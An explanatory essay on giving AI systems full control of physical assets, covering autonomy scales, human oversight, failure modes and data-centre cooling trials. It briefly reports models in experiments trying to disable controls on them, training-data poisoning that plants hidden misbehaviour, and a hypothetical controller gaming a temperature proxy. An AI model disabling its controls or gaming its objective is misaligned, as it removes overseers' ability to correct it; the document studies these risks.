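# The Risks of Giving AI Systems Full Control over Physical Assets without Human Oversight

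## What it means to give a machine full control

Software can advise the people who run a water works, or it can run part of the works itself. An advisory program reads the pressure sensors and recommends opening a valve to 40 per cent, and an operator decides whether to do it. A controlling program reads the same sensors and opens the valve itself. The code may be identical up to that last step, but only the controlling program has operational authority, meaning the power to decide and carry out actions without anyone's approval.

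Engineers have long debated how much authority AI systems should have over physical assets, and the question has more recently become political. A physical asset is any thing in the world that someone can operate, damage or use to do damage, such as a vehicle, a power plant, a shop's stock or a weapon. Critics of full control argue that an AI system should not have complete operational authority over such assets when it does not understand the human rules and circumstances around them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) trace this concern back through decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. They argue that the scale, complexity and opacity of the systems have changed. The systems now include agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or machines.

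### Capability, authority and reversibility

Discussions of machine control often fail to distinguish how capable a system is, how much authority it has, and how easily people can undo its actions. A program that predicts a reservoir's level better than any engineer is highly capable, but it has no authority if it only displays its predictions. A float switch, which starts a cellar pump when the water rises, can do only one thing, but it does so without anyone's approval.

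*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades agents by the role their user plays and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-bounded task. A system that becomes more capable therefore gains more authority only if somebody grants it.

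Whether an action can be reversed depends more on the action and its surroundings than on the system that takes it. If an irrigation valve is shut by mistake, a farmer who notices at once loses a few minutes, but if nobody notices for two weeks in July, the crop is lost. Shutting a valve on a large main too fast can send a pressure wave down the pipe and burst it, and no later command can repair the damage. A flooded substation can't be restored from a backup, as a mistakenly edited file usually can.

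Full control can be harmless. A thermostat is a crude device that adjusts the heating without anyone's approval, but a wrong setting only makes a room chilly. Full control becomes a concern when the machine's actions are hard to undo. A more capable machine makes fewer errors, but it still acts without approval, and its actions are still hard to undo.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long tried to define the steps between a machine that gives advice and one that has control. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which examined how people could operate submersible vehicles and their robot arms from a distance, and how much of the work an onboard computer might take over. It distinguishes ten levels of autonomy, based on how much a machine decides and does without a person. The table gives a shortened version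 of each level, with an example from an invented farm irrigation system.

| Level | Division of work | The irrigation system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job | The farmer feels the soil and opens the valves |
| 2 | The computer lists the options | A screen lists the fields that could take water today |
| 3 | The computer lists options and suggests one | The screen marks the north field as the best choice |
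| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The program draws up tonight's schedule; the farmer follows it or ignores it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The farmer presses "approve" and the valves open |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it | The farmer has 30 minutes to cancel |
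| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | The valves open at two in the morning; a report arrives at six |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | The farmer has to open the log to find out |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | A message arrives only when the program rates the event important |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all and whether to report | The fields may or may not get water, and the farmer may or may not hear of it |

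At level 5 the machine waits for the farmer's approval, so the fields stay dry if the farmer is asleep. At level 6 it waters them unless the farmer objects. From level 7 upwards the machine's power to act hardly grows, and the levels differ mostly in how much the human finds out afterwards.

A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which functions are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers consider four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. One farm may use soil probes and a computed forecast while the farmer still chooses which valves to open. On another, the farmer checks the soil by hand and enters the observations, and the program does the rest. Both farms are partly automated, but they will go wrong in different ways. Leaving the final decision to a human may also be a weak safeguard, because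 a farmer who relies on a program's summary of a program's measurements has the authority to overrule it but may have no independent grounds for doing so. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination tasks.

Drivers are more likely to know the scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from level 0, no driving automation, to level 5, full driving automation. An older summary sheet, SAE's *Automated driving*, sorts the levels by who steers, who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. Up to level 2, a human driver watches the road, even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the person in the seat must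 take over on request. A level 4 car also works only within set conditions, but it does not depend on a person responding to such a request. Level 5 removes those conditions and, in the earlier wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, covers every road and all weather that a human driver could manage.

ISO and SAE's joint edition of the *Taxonomy* (2021) gives a traffic-jam feature for motorways as an example of level 3, and a feature that drives by itself inside a mapped-out city centre as an example of level 4. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation* explains that if a snowstorm begins, a level 3 system may alert the driver to resume driving. A level 4 car has to bring itself to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. This is a kind of fallback state, the condition a machine goes to when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping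 or returning to manual control.

Irrigation systems also need a fallback for failures. A controller that calls the farmer when a probe fails resembles level 3, and one that closes every valve by itself resembles level 4. Closing the valves is safe in a mild spring but harms the crop in a heatwave.

SAE's levels describe the roles a design assigns to the person and the system, regardless of what either actually does. SAE notes that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. A level is therefore not evidence that whoever should be paying attention is doing so.

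### The person in, on or out of the loop

Lawyers and military planners tend to use coarser terms. A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can stop it in time. On the farm, the farmer is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop at levels 7 to 10. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a five-step scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) with the same divisions. In one mode the system acts once the human agrees, in the next the human can only veto, and at the highest level the human does nothing.

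Whatever a person's position in the system, they can help only if they notice that something is going wrong, have time to act, and have the power to intervene.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of noticing and of power, which it calls epistemic access and causal power. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, which risks are near, and what an intervention would do. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. For a factory robot, that might mean a stop button. For software that ranks university applications, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. The paper warns of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or a supervisor's right to object in an office where everyone ignores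 the objections by default.

Human control also requires enough time to act, because a person who knows what a system is doing and has a working button to stop it can still be too late. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of the idea of "meaningful human control", includes the requirement that people be able to make informed choices within adequate timeframes. Thirty minutes to cancel a watering schedule is ample at noon, but it is no use at two in the morning if the person who could cancel it is asleep.

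Sterz and colleagues add two requirements that concern the overseer's state. One is self-control, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as being in charge of one's own actions, and neither tired nor drunk. The other is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer has to want to do the job properly. The design of the job can destroy self-control. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the operator fails this requirement through no fault of their own.

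Even an alert and willing overseer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The overseer stops looking for the evidence that would reveal an error. People also make the opposite mistake, overruling a machine that was right because they distrust it or are too confident in themselves.

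Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. On a farm, for example, someone who has not set a valve by hand for three years has to do it on the day the controller fails. One response has been to stop short of full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is going on when they have to step in.

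The record of human oversight is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, but they also note a lack of evidence that people and systems can reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. A badly designed arrangement can also create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues regard this as worse than plain failure.

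### The argument and its premises

With these terms in place, the case against full control takes four lines.

1. An AI system acts on what its training and its sensors cover.
2. Human institutions, among them laws, customs, emergency practice and unwritten duties, lie partly outside that coverage.
3. Errors with physical assets are often irreversible.
4. Therefore someone who understands the context must be able to intervene before such an error takes effect.

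The demand that people be able to intervene in time goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that people can always correct the machines they build. He accepted that people can in principle understand any machine they build, but argued that they may do so only long after it has finished its task. People who supervise a fast machine may therefore respond too late, like a driver who brakes too slowly to avoid a wall.

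Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough. A supervisor who cannot keep pace with a machine's data may not know when to turn it off. Wiener compared this supervisor to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because no signals come back from the limbs about their position. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's 1960 discussion therefore covers knowledge, time and power, though he did not list them as conditions.

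His conclusion was conditional, and it differs from the fourth line above. He wrote that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene before it is complete, its owners had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The owners can therefore be safe either by keeping the ability to interfere or by getting the purpose exactly right. The premise about institutions rules out the second option, because if part of what people want lies in unwritten customs and duties, nobody can write it into a machine's purpose.

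How well the premise holds depends on the system. A valve controller that receives six pressure readings has no access to law or custom. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text and can also act through tools. Its training text contains more law and more accounts of emergencies than any plant operator could study. The premise is weaker for such a model, but it still holds in part, because the training text won't include an agreement the neighbours made last week, and the model must still apply the rules it can recite to the case at hand.

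The inference to the conclusion is more open to attack than any of the premises, because it assumes that the person who intervenes will do more good than harm. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. If an operator halts a properly working machine often enough, the halts become the main hazard. Only evidence about a particular asset and its oversight arrangement can settle whether that is so.

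Human approval can also be too slow. Automatic emergency braking acts without the driver's approval because the driver cannot react in time, so a rule that a human must approve every dangerous action would prohibit it. Liu and Xu would set an AI system's authority according to risk. In their scheme, AI may have full autonomy over routine work such as data entry, needs human supervision for tasks such as content moderation, and serves only as a support tool where the stakes are highest, as with surgical robots and autonomous weapons. The scheme is sensible for decisions that can wait, but it does not suit dangerous actions that must happen within half a second. Those actions need a safeguard that does not depend on a person watching, such as a safety envelope, which is a set of limits on the system's actions enforced by something other than the system itself.

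The defensible version of the argument is that people who know the context should be able to intervene wherever a human can act in time, and that where no human can, someone must limit in advance what the machine can do. The argument does not support a ban on machines that act by themselves.

### How a controller goes wrong

A system can fail without any part of it breaking. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations covered in a system's training and those that arise in use. Suppose an irrigation controller has learned from eight years of readings by soil probes that measure electrical conductivity. In the ninth summer the well runs low and the farmer switches to a brackish one. Salt water conducts better than fresh, so the probes give high readings in fields that are drying out, and the controller keeps the valves shut. Every component works as designed, but the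 relationship between conductivity and moisture that the controller learned has changed.

The goal a system is given may be at fault. A proxy objective is a measurable goal that owners give a system in place of what they really want. Imagine a controller for a frozen fish warehouse whose goal is to use as little electricity as possible while keeping every hourly temperature reading below minus 18 degrees. It learns to cut the compressors just after each reading and run them hard before the next. Every recorded temperature meets the limit, but the fish thaws and refreezes all day. More data would not help, because the controller already does very well at the goal its owners set.

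Wiener gave two examples of the same fault. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that has learned war from a war game may win "a nominal victory on points" and lose everything the country cared about, including its survival. The bottle factory shows that an irreversible error can develop slowly. It only has to go unnoticed by the owner until it is too late, and anyone checking the warehouse would have had six months to notice it.

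The third cause is missing context, where the system lacks a fact about people's circumstances that would change the right action. For example, a system might lock the gates of an industrial estate at eight every evening. Its sensors work, the evening resembles a thousand others, and its owners want the gates locked at eight. But when the river rises, people in the village below drive out through the estate because their own road floods first. They have done so for forty years, and no one ever wrote it down. If the river rises one evening, the system will still lock the gates at eight and block the villagers' way out.

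A supervisor's chance of noticing the problem differs in each case. In the irrigation case, anyone who walks the field can see the wilting leaves. At the fish warehouse, the temperature log shows only good figures, so a supervisor who relies on it would have to open a crate to find the problem. On the estate, the control screen shows no fault because nothing has malfunctioned. Only someone who knows about the flood road would use the override, and that person may well live in the village and have no access to the control room. Sterz and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that an overseer will sometimes need normative, social or cultural knowledge to judge a risk correctly.

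## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think a chance to intervene is not enough. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that nobody should build the most independent kind of agent. They accept agents that leave people some control, but object to systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because such a system could use that freedom to override the people in charge of it.

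### Five levels and fourteen values

Their scale, adapted from Roucher and colleagues (2024), ranks agents by how much the AI model controls the steps a program takes. The last column of the table adds examples from the invented irrigation system.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | The irrigation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | The model summarises the probe readings on a screen |
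| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works | The model picks "water" or "wait", and fixed code does the rest |
| Tool call | How a function runs, and with what settings | What the functions do | The model sets the north valve to open for 40 minutes |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | The model waters, rereads the probes and repeats until it stops itself |
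| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing further | The model writes and runs a new program for the pump |

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from marketing material, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They drew up a list of fourteen values from these claims and considered how each is affected as the model takes over more decisions. For flexibility, privacy, safety and security, they find that the risk grows. Flaws in the underlying model harm accuracy, consistency, trust, truthfulness and humanlikeness at every level of autonomy, and more autonomy makes the damage worse. For assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability, the benefits can grow along with the risks.

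The proposal's arguments about safety and security bear most directly on physical assets. Developers write guardrails for the actions they can foresee, but an agent that writes new code can create actions those guardrails don't cover. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders, but they lose that assurance at the fifth level. Steps that look safe individually may also be harmful in combination.

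Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. They reason from how autonomy could cause harm and did not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy. Their list includes five values that more autonomy might serve, so the conclusion holds only if a less autonomous, multi-step agent can deliver nearly all the same benefits. They assume this and do not test it.

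The proposal's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing one warning system with another. The episode is good evidence for human checking when, as in this case, people have a second source of evidence and the computers can only issue warnings.

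The scale is an incomplete guide to the risks of giving AI control over physical assets. A model that decides whether fixed code opens or closes a dam's spillway is only a router, the second-lowest level, even if nobody can stop it, but a model that writes a short program to sort a spreadsheet meets the table's test for the top level. Coding agents now routinely write such programs, so the classification depends heavily on what counts as a predefined constraint.

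### What the user can still do

The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* closes the gap, because it grades agents by the role left to the user. The essay takes a single agent, with the same model and tools throughout, and gives it the same research task at five levels:

- As an **operator**, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a **collaborator**, the user shares the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it.
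- As a **consultant**, the user gives advice and can pause the agent, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The spillway model is at the top of this scale if its operators can only switch it off. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the range of things a system can do. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. Most industrial controllers are similar, except that their few actions move water or current.

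The essay proposes "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that it behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify it for particular tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed, so a certificate for one reservoir would presumably not cover another.

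Two concessions in the essay weaken any rule based only on autonomy levels. First, an agent that needs only a user's simple approval to act may be about as risky as one that doesn't ask. Second, the top level may be justified where users would introduce errors that the agent would avoid, or where a sealed environment keeps the consequences from reaching the outside world. The proposal by Mitchell and colleagues does not include these exceptions.

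### The adviser and the executive

Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, drew a simpler distinction between AI that advises and AI with executive power in *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, an essay for The Conversation (2023). Thierry had been relaxed about the first but became alarmed at the prospect of the second. An AI adviser might explain how to build a conservatory, while an AI with executive power might pick the contractors and pay them from the owner's budget. Thierry makes the same contrast between a program that reads X-rays and one that also prescribes the treatment.

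Thierry's reason is that AI has no emotions and so cannot weigh the harm to people from an otherwise rational choice. If asked to solve the climate crisis, it might begin by reducing the population. Thierry also imagines an AI shutting off heating in midwinter, or adjusting the controls of food farms so gradually that nobody notices until the crops are lost.

Lack of emotion is a doubtful reason to deny a machine full control. A pacemaker has no emotions, yet patients benefit from its full control of their heartbeat. Thierry's scenarios are frightening because the AI's power is so broad, as when it recovers debts and maximises profits "with no limits on how to do this". Withholding executive power would not remove every danger either. In Thierry's last scenario, an AI fakes an attack on a nuclear state and people launch the retaliation, so the AI only has to be a convincing adviser.

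*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition, based on a scale from Zeigler (1990). At the first level, a system achieves objectives set by people. At the second, it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third, it develops its own objectives. The paper defines fully autonomous AI as a third-level system without "responsible human oversight".

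The best of their twelve arguments concern faults that even a year of good results would not reveal. Attackers can add doctored examples to a neural network's training data, sometimes fewer than 50, so that it misbehaves on inputs they choose but otherwise performs normally. A model's written reasoning may omit part of what led to its answer. In experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024), models that had been strongly nudged towards a goal tried to disable the controls on them. The argument about written reasoning also counts against human oversight, though, because a reviewer who relies on that reasoning may approve an action on false grounds.

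Other arguments on the list are weaker. Adewumi and colleagues cite a count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI incidents stayed below 100 for seven years and then rose past 600 after February 2023. This count is weak evidence about autonomy because it draws on press reports, and the rise began a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when far more people were using AI and far more journalists were writing about it.

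They also answer six counterarguments, with uneven success. One is that a truly autonomous agent, in Kant's sense, acts on universal moral principles and would therefore be ethical. They reply that humans are supposed to be autonomous too, and still wage wars and discriminate. They reject the claim that developers' safety testing is sufficient because testing guarantees nothing, which is true but applies equally to human oversight. The most practical objection is that keeping people in the loop slows everything down. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value, which may be true but doesn't address speed.

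Adewumi and colleagues let developers decide what responsible oversight should involve in each field. This makes their thesis hard to deny, because few people would defend irresponsible oversight, and it leaves open whether people can provide responsible oversight.

### Can people do the reviewing?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls keeping a human in the loop "often impractical". Some decisions are too fast or too numerous for people to review, as in a chat service with millions of users. Reviewers can also add their own errors to the machine's, and they are prone to automation bias. As an alternative, the report describes sandboxing, which limits what an agent can affect. It notes that sandboxing won't always work for a system that has to act directly in the world, as one that runs a physical asset does.

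Defenders of oversight have mostly responded by proposing that people review fewer actions and choose them more carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring approval at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and would relax the requirement as an agent demonstrates its reliability. Relaxing it is sensible, provided that the agent continues to face the kinds of situations in which it proved reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) suggests restricting what an agent can do without further authorisation, so that reviewers have fewer, more important cases to review.

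Giving reviewers fewer cases would help, because they wear out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom co-wrote the 2025 proposal, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must supervise an agent while trying to finish a job, and the agent keeps interrupting them to ask for permission. After enough requests, they stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers come to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their own skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. The three researchers call on developers to build in deliberate pauses and on employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in practice.

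AI errors can mislead specialists too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. A reviewer may therefore make a mistake with an AI that they would not have made alone.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, calls human review of general-purpose AI conceptually incoherent for many tasks. An officer who knows the wider case can judge whether a narrow tool's result makes sense, because the tool does only one technical job. But a general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly would take the time and expertise it was supposed to save. This argument is persuasive for a long written analysis, but less so for a proposal to open a spillway, which an engineer may be able to check against the river level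 in a minute, regardless of how the system arrived at it.

### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he blames older one-dimensional scales for this assumption and replaces them with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. He argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

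Pumps that give pain relief after surgery show the difference between automation and control. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little of either. A more automated pump could choose doses from body sensors, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A handheld trigger gives the patient control, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses guards against overdosing. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, lets software adjust the dose to the patient and the illness, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

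Shneiderman accepts low human control for devices that cannot wait for a person, such as airbags, pacemakers and automatic emergency braking, if they are carefully designed, extensively tested and monitored in use. Too much human control is also dangerous, which is why an aircraft's reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the software, and the pilots had not been trained to override it.

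The two axes answer the claim that people must choose between a useful machine and a controllable one, but partly by changing what control means. Someone in a lift chooses the floor and leaves the motor, brakes and doors to the machine. The passenger controls the goal within limits that engineers set beforehand, which works because lift shafts are all much alike. This kind of control would not have helped the villagers whose flood road ran through a locked estate, because the owners had chosen the goal themselves. Shneiderman also concedes that nobody yet has objective measures of control and autonomy, so a designer's claim to have achieved both is hard to refute.

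### Control as a matter for institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that keeping control of AI requires a step as drastic as prohibition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect its economic and social effects to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. On this view, AI systems gain authority only as fast as people and organisations give it to them.

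In their more recent essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they say that institutions need serious reform to cope. They also criticise people who treat existing arrangements as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". If they are right about the cars, each year of delay leads to avoidable deaths, as does a rule that keeps a human in charge.

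The disagreement with Mitchell and colleagues is smaller than it looks, since both sides want people to stay in control. They differ over whether ordinary institutions will ensure this. Slow adoption on average does little to prevent a single water company from giving an AI system control of its valves next month to save on night shifts. A general ban would stop that company, but it would also stop careful ones.

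### When review pays

Part of this dispute is about costs, and simple arithmetic can narrow it. Let *p* be the chance that a machine's proposed action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from a wrong action that goes ahead. Review pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > the cost of the review and the delay.

Suppose that one action in a thousand is wrong (*p* = 0.001) and that the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones (*c* = 0.6). If a wrong action costs 50,000 dollars, review saves an average of 0.001 × 0.6 × 50,000 = 30 dollars per decision. If it costs 500 dollars, review saves 30 cents. A reviewer who earns 60 dollars an hour and spends five minutes on each case costs 5 dollars per decision, before any cost of delay. At that rate, review saves more than it costs only when a wrong action would cost more than about 8,300 dollars.

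The catch rate *c* matters as much as the stakes. If fatigue cuts *c* from 0.6 to 0.1, reviewing each 50,000-dollar action is worth only 5 dollars, which barely covers the reviewer's wages. Review is also worth less when the machine is more reliable. At an error rate *p* of one in ten thousand, the same review is worth 3 dollars even if the reviewer is alert. Reviewers of a reliable machine seldom stay alert, so *p* and *c* tend to fall together.

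Reviewers also block sound actions by mistake. If they block one in a hundred, and each mistake costs 1,000 dollars, this adds about 10 dollars to the average cost of a decision. Wages had already reduced the original 30 dollars to 15, so about 5 remain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the cost of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, and this calculation supports that warning for cheap, reversible actions.

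The formula applies to one decision at a time, so it doesn't account for what happens when many machines run the same software. Imagine a thousand pumps that each make one risky decision a day, with the same *p* and a loss of 50,000 dollars per error. If the errors are independent, about one pump fails each day. If they all come from a shared fault, nothing happens on most days, but on one day in a thousand every pump fails, costing 50 million dollars. The average daily loss is the same in both cases. But a repair crew that can deal with one flooded street cannot deal with a thousand, so the true loss from a shared fault is probably much larger than 50 million dollars. A reviewer who could catch 60 per cent of scattered errors would also be overwhelmed. A shared fault makes catching the first failure more valuable, if someone can then halt the other pumps.

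Some losses have no agreed price. A company can price a ruined pump but not the drowning of a family, and it may leave out losses to people who never agreed to the risk. Any figure it chooses for the loss, *L*, therefore determines the result in advance. The error probability, *p*, is also unreliable because it is estimated from past situations, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can cause a rare error at will.

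When the possible loss *L* is unknown or unbounded, as it may be for an agent that can write code to give itself new abilities, limiting the loss often makes more sense than hiring more reviewers. If a purchasing agent could lose 50,000 dollars on one bad order, a bank can reduce that to 500 by refusing anything larger. Reviewing an order is then worth only 30 cents, and the owner can do without it. The bank also has to cap the daily total, or the agent could still lose 50,000 dollars in a hundred orders of 500 dollars each.

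## Google's data-centre cooling: machine control within set limits

Engineers can limit what software does to physical equipment, as Google did when it let software run the cooling in its data centres. A data centre is a building full of servers, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Chillers (large refrigeration machines), pumps and cooling towers carry the heat outside, and if they remove too little, the servers overheat.

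### From recommendations to direct control

Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, at first said he still wanted engineers to review whatever the software recommended (Data Center Knowledge, 2014). The next version also made recommendations, which operators vetted and applied by hand. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would take the plant past its limits.

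Evans and Gao reported a 40 per cent cut in the energy used for cooling, which reduced the building's total energy overhead by 15 per cent. If a building draws 112 units of energy for every 100 that reach the computers, a 15 per cent cut reduces the overhead from 12 units to about 10. The published evidence was thin, mainly a graph of one typical test day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

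The operators learned from the recommendations, for instance that it was better to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they told DeepMind that applying the settings took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced a system that applied the settings itself, while the operators supervised it instead of approving its changes as they had before.

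### The control cycle and its safeguards

The 2018 system repeated the same steps every five minutes:

1. A program in the cloud collected a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discarded settings that broke its safety limits or that it had little confidence in, and chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
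4. It sent the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits.
5. The local system put them into effect.

The operators wrote the limits that the cloud program used. The local controller had a separate set, so a fault in the cloud alone could not widen the range of commands the plant would accept. If the AI still broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and the system smoothed the handover to avoid abrupt changes in equipment settings. The rules that normally run such plants were the backup. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the program's.

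Only the manual override depended on someone paying attention. The other safeguards would have worked with a bored operator or a distracted one.

Even an alert operator could find the program hard to judge, because a strange setting that comes from a sound calculation looks much like one that comes from a faulty sensor. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) describes how, during a tornado watch in the American Midwest, the AI changed a plant's settings in a way its operators found counterintuitive. When they looked more closely, the change proved to be the right way to save energy in those conditions. An operator who had overruled it at once would have wasted some electricity.

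Gamble and Gao reported that efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. They credited the growing amount of training data, but a comparison with the past cannot separate the software's learning from other changes at the sites. The 30 per cent figure is an average over several data centres and the 40 per cent figure from 2016 was a best result, so the two do not show that direct control saved less. Google had, however, kept the new system within a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

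### A trial in two commercial buildings

A later trial had a better comparison and a fuller description. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a similar controller on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and measuring the results. The researchers worked with Trane, a company that supplies building controls, and alternated daily between their controller and Trane's conventional one at each site for three months. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, although Trane had tuned its controller beforehand. The savings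 shrank on hot, busy days, when the equipment was running near capacity and the controller had few choices.

Every five minutes the controller considered about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks, trained separately, predicted what each combination would do, and the controller treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. It kept a combination only if

*average prediction* + *spread of the predictions* ≤ *limit*.

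Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks predict 44.5°F on average. Adding a spread of 0.3 degrees gives 44.8°F, so the action stays on the list. A spread of 0.7 degrees gives 45.2°F, so the controller rejects the action. The test works when the networks' predictions differ in unfamiliar conditions. If all ten networks learned the same mistake from the same data, their predictions would match and the action would pass.

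The plants ran under conventional control until an operator flipped a switch to give the AI control. They returned to conventional control automatically if the AI exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Either side could also switch the AI off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

Much of the researchers' difficulty was in setting the limits. Building managers could tell at once whether something was wrong, but they had never had to write down everything that might be. They and the researchers settled on 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings. Some contradicted each other, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller had been breaking them too. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the AI's actions stayed within their limits,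 but could keep sensor readings within theirs only as far as the predictions were right. Under the AI, readings sometimes exceeded their limits, about as often as under the conventional controller.

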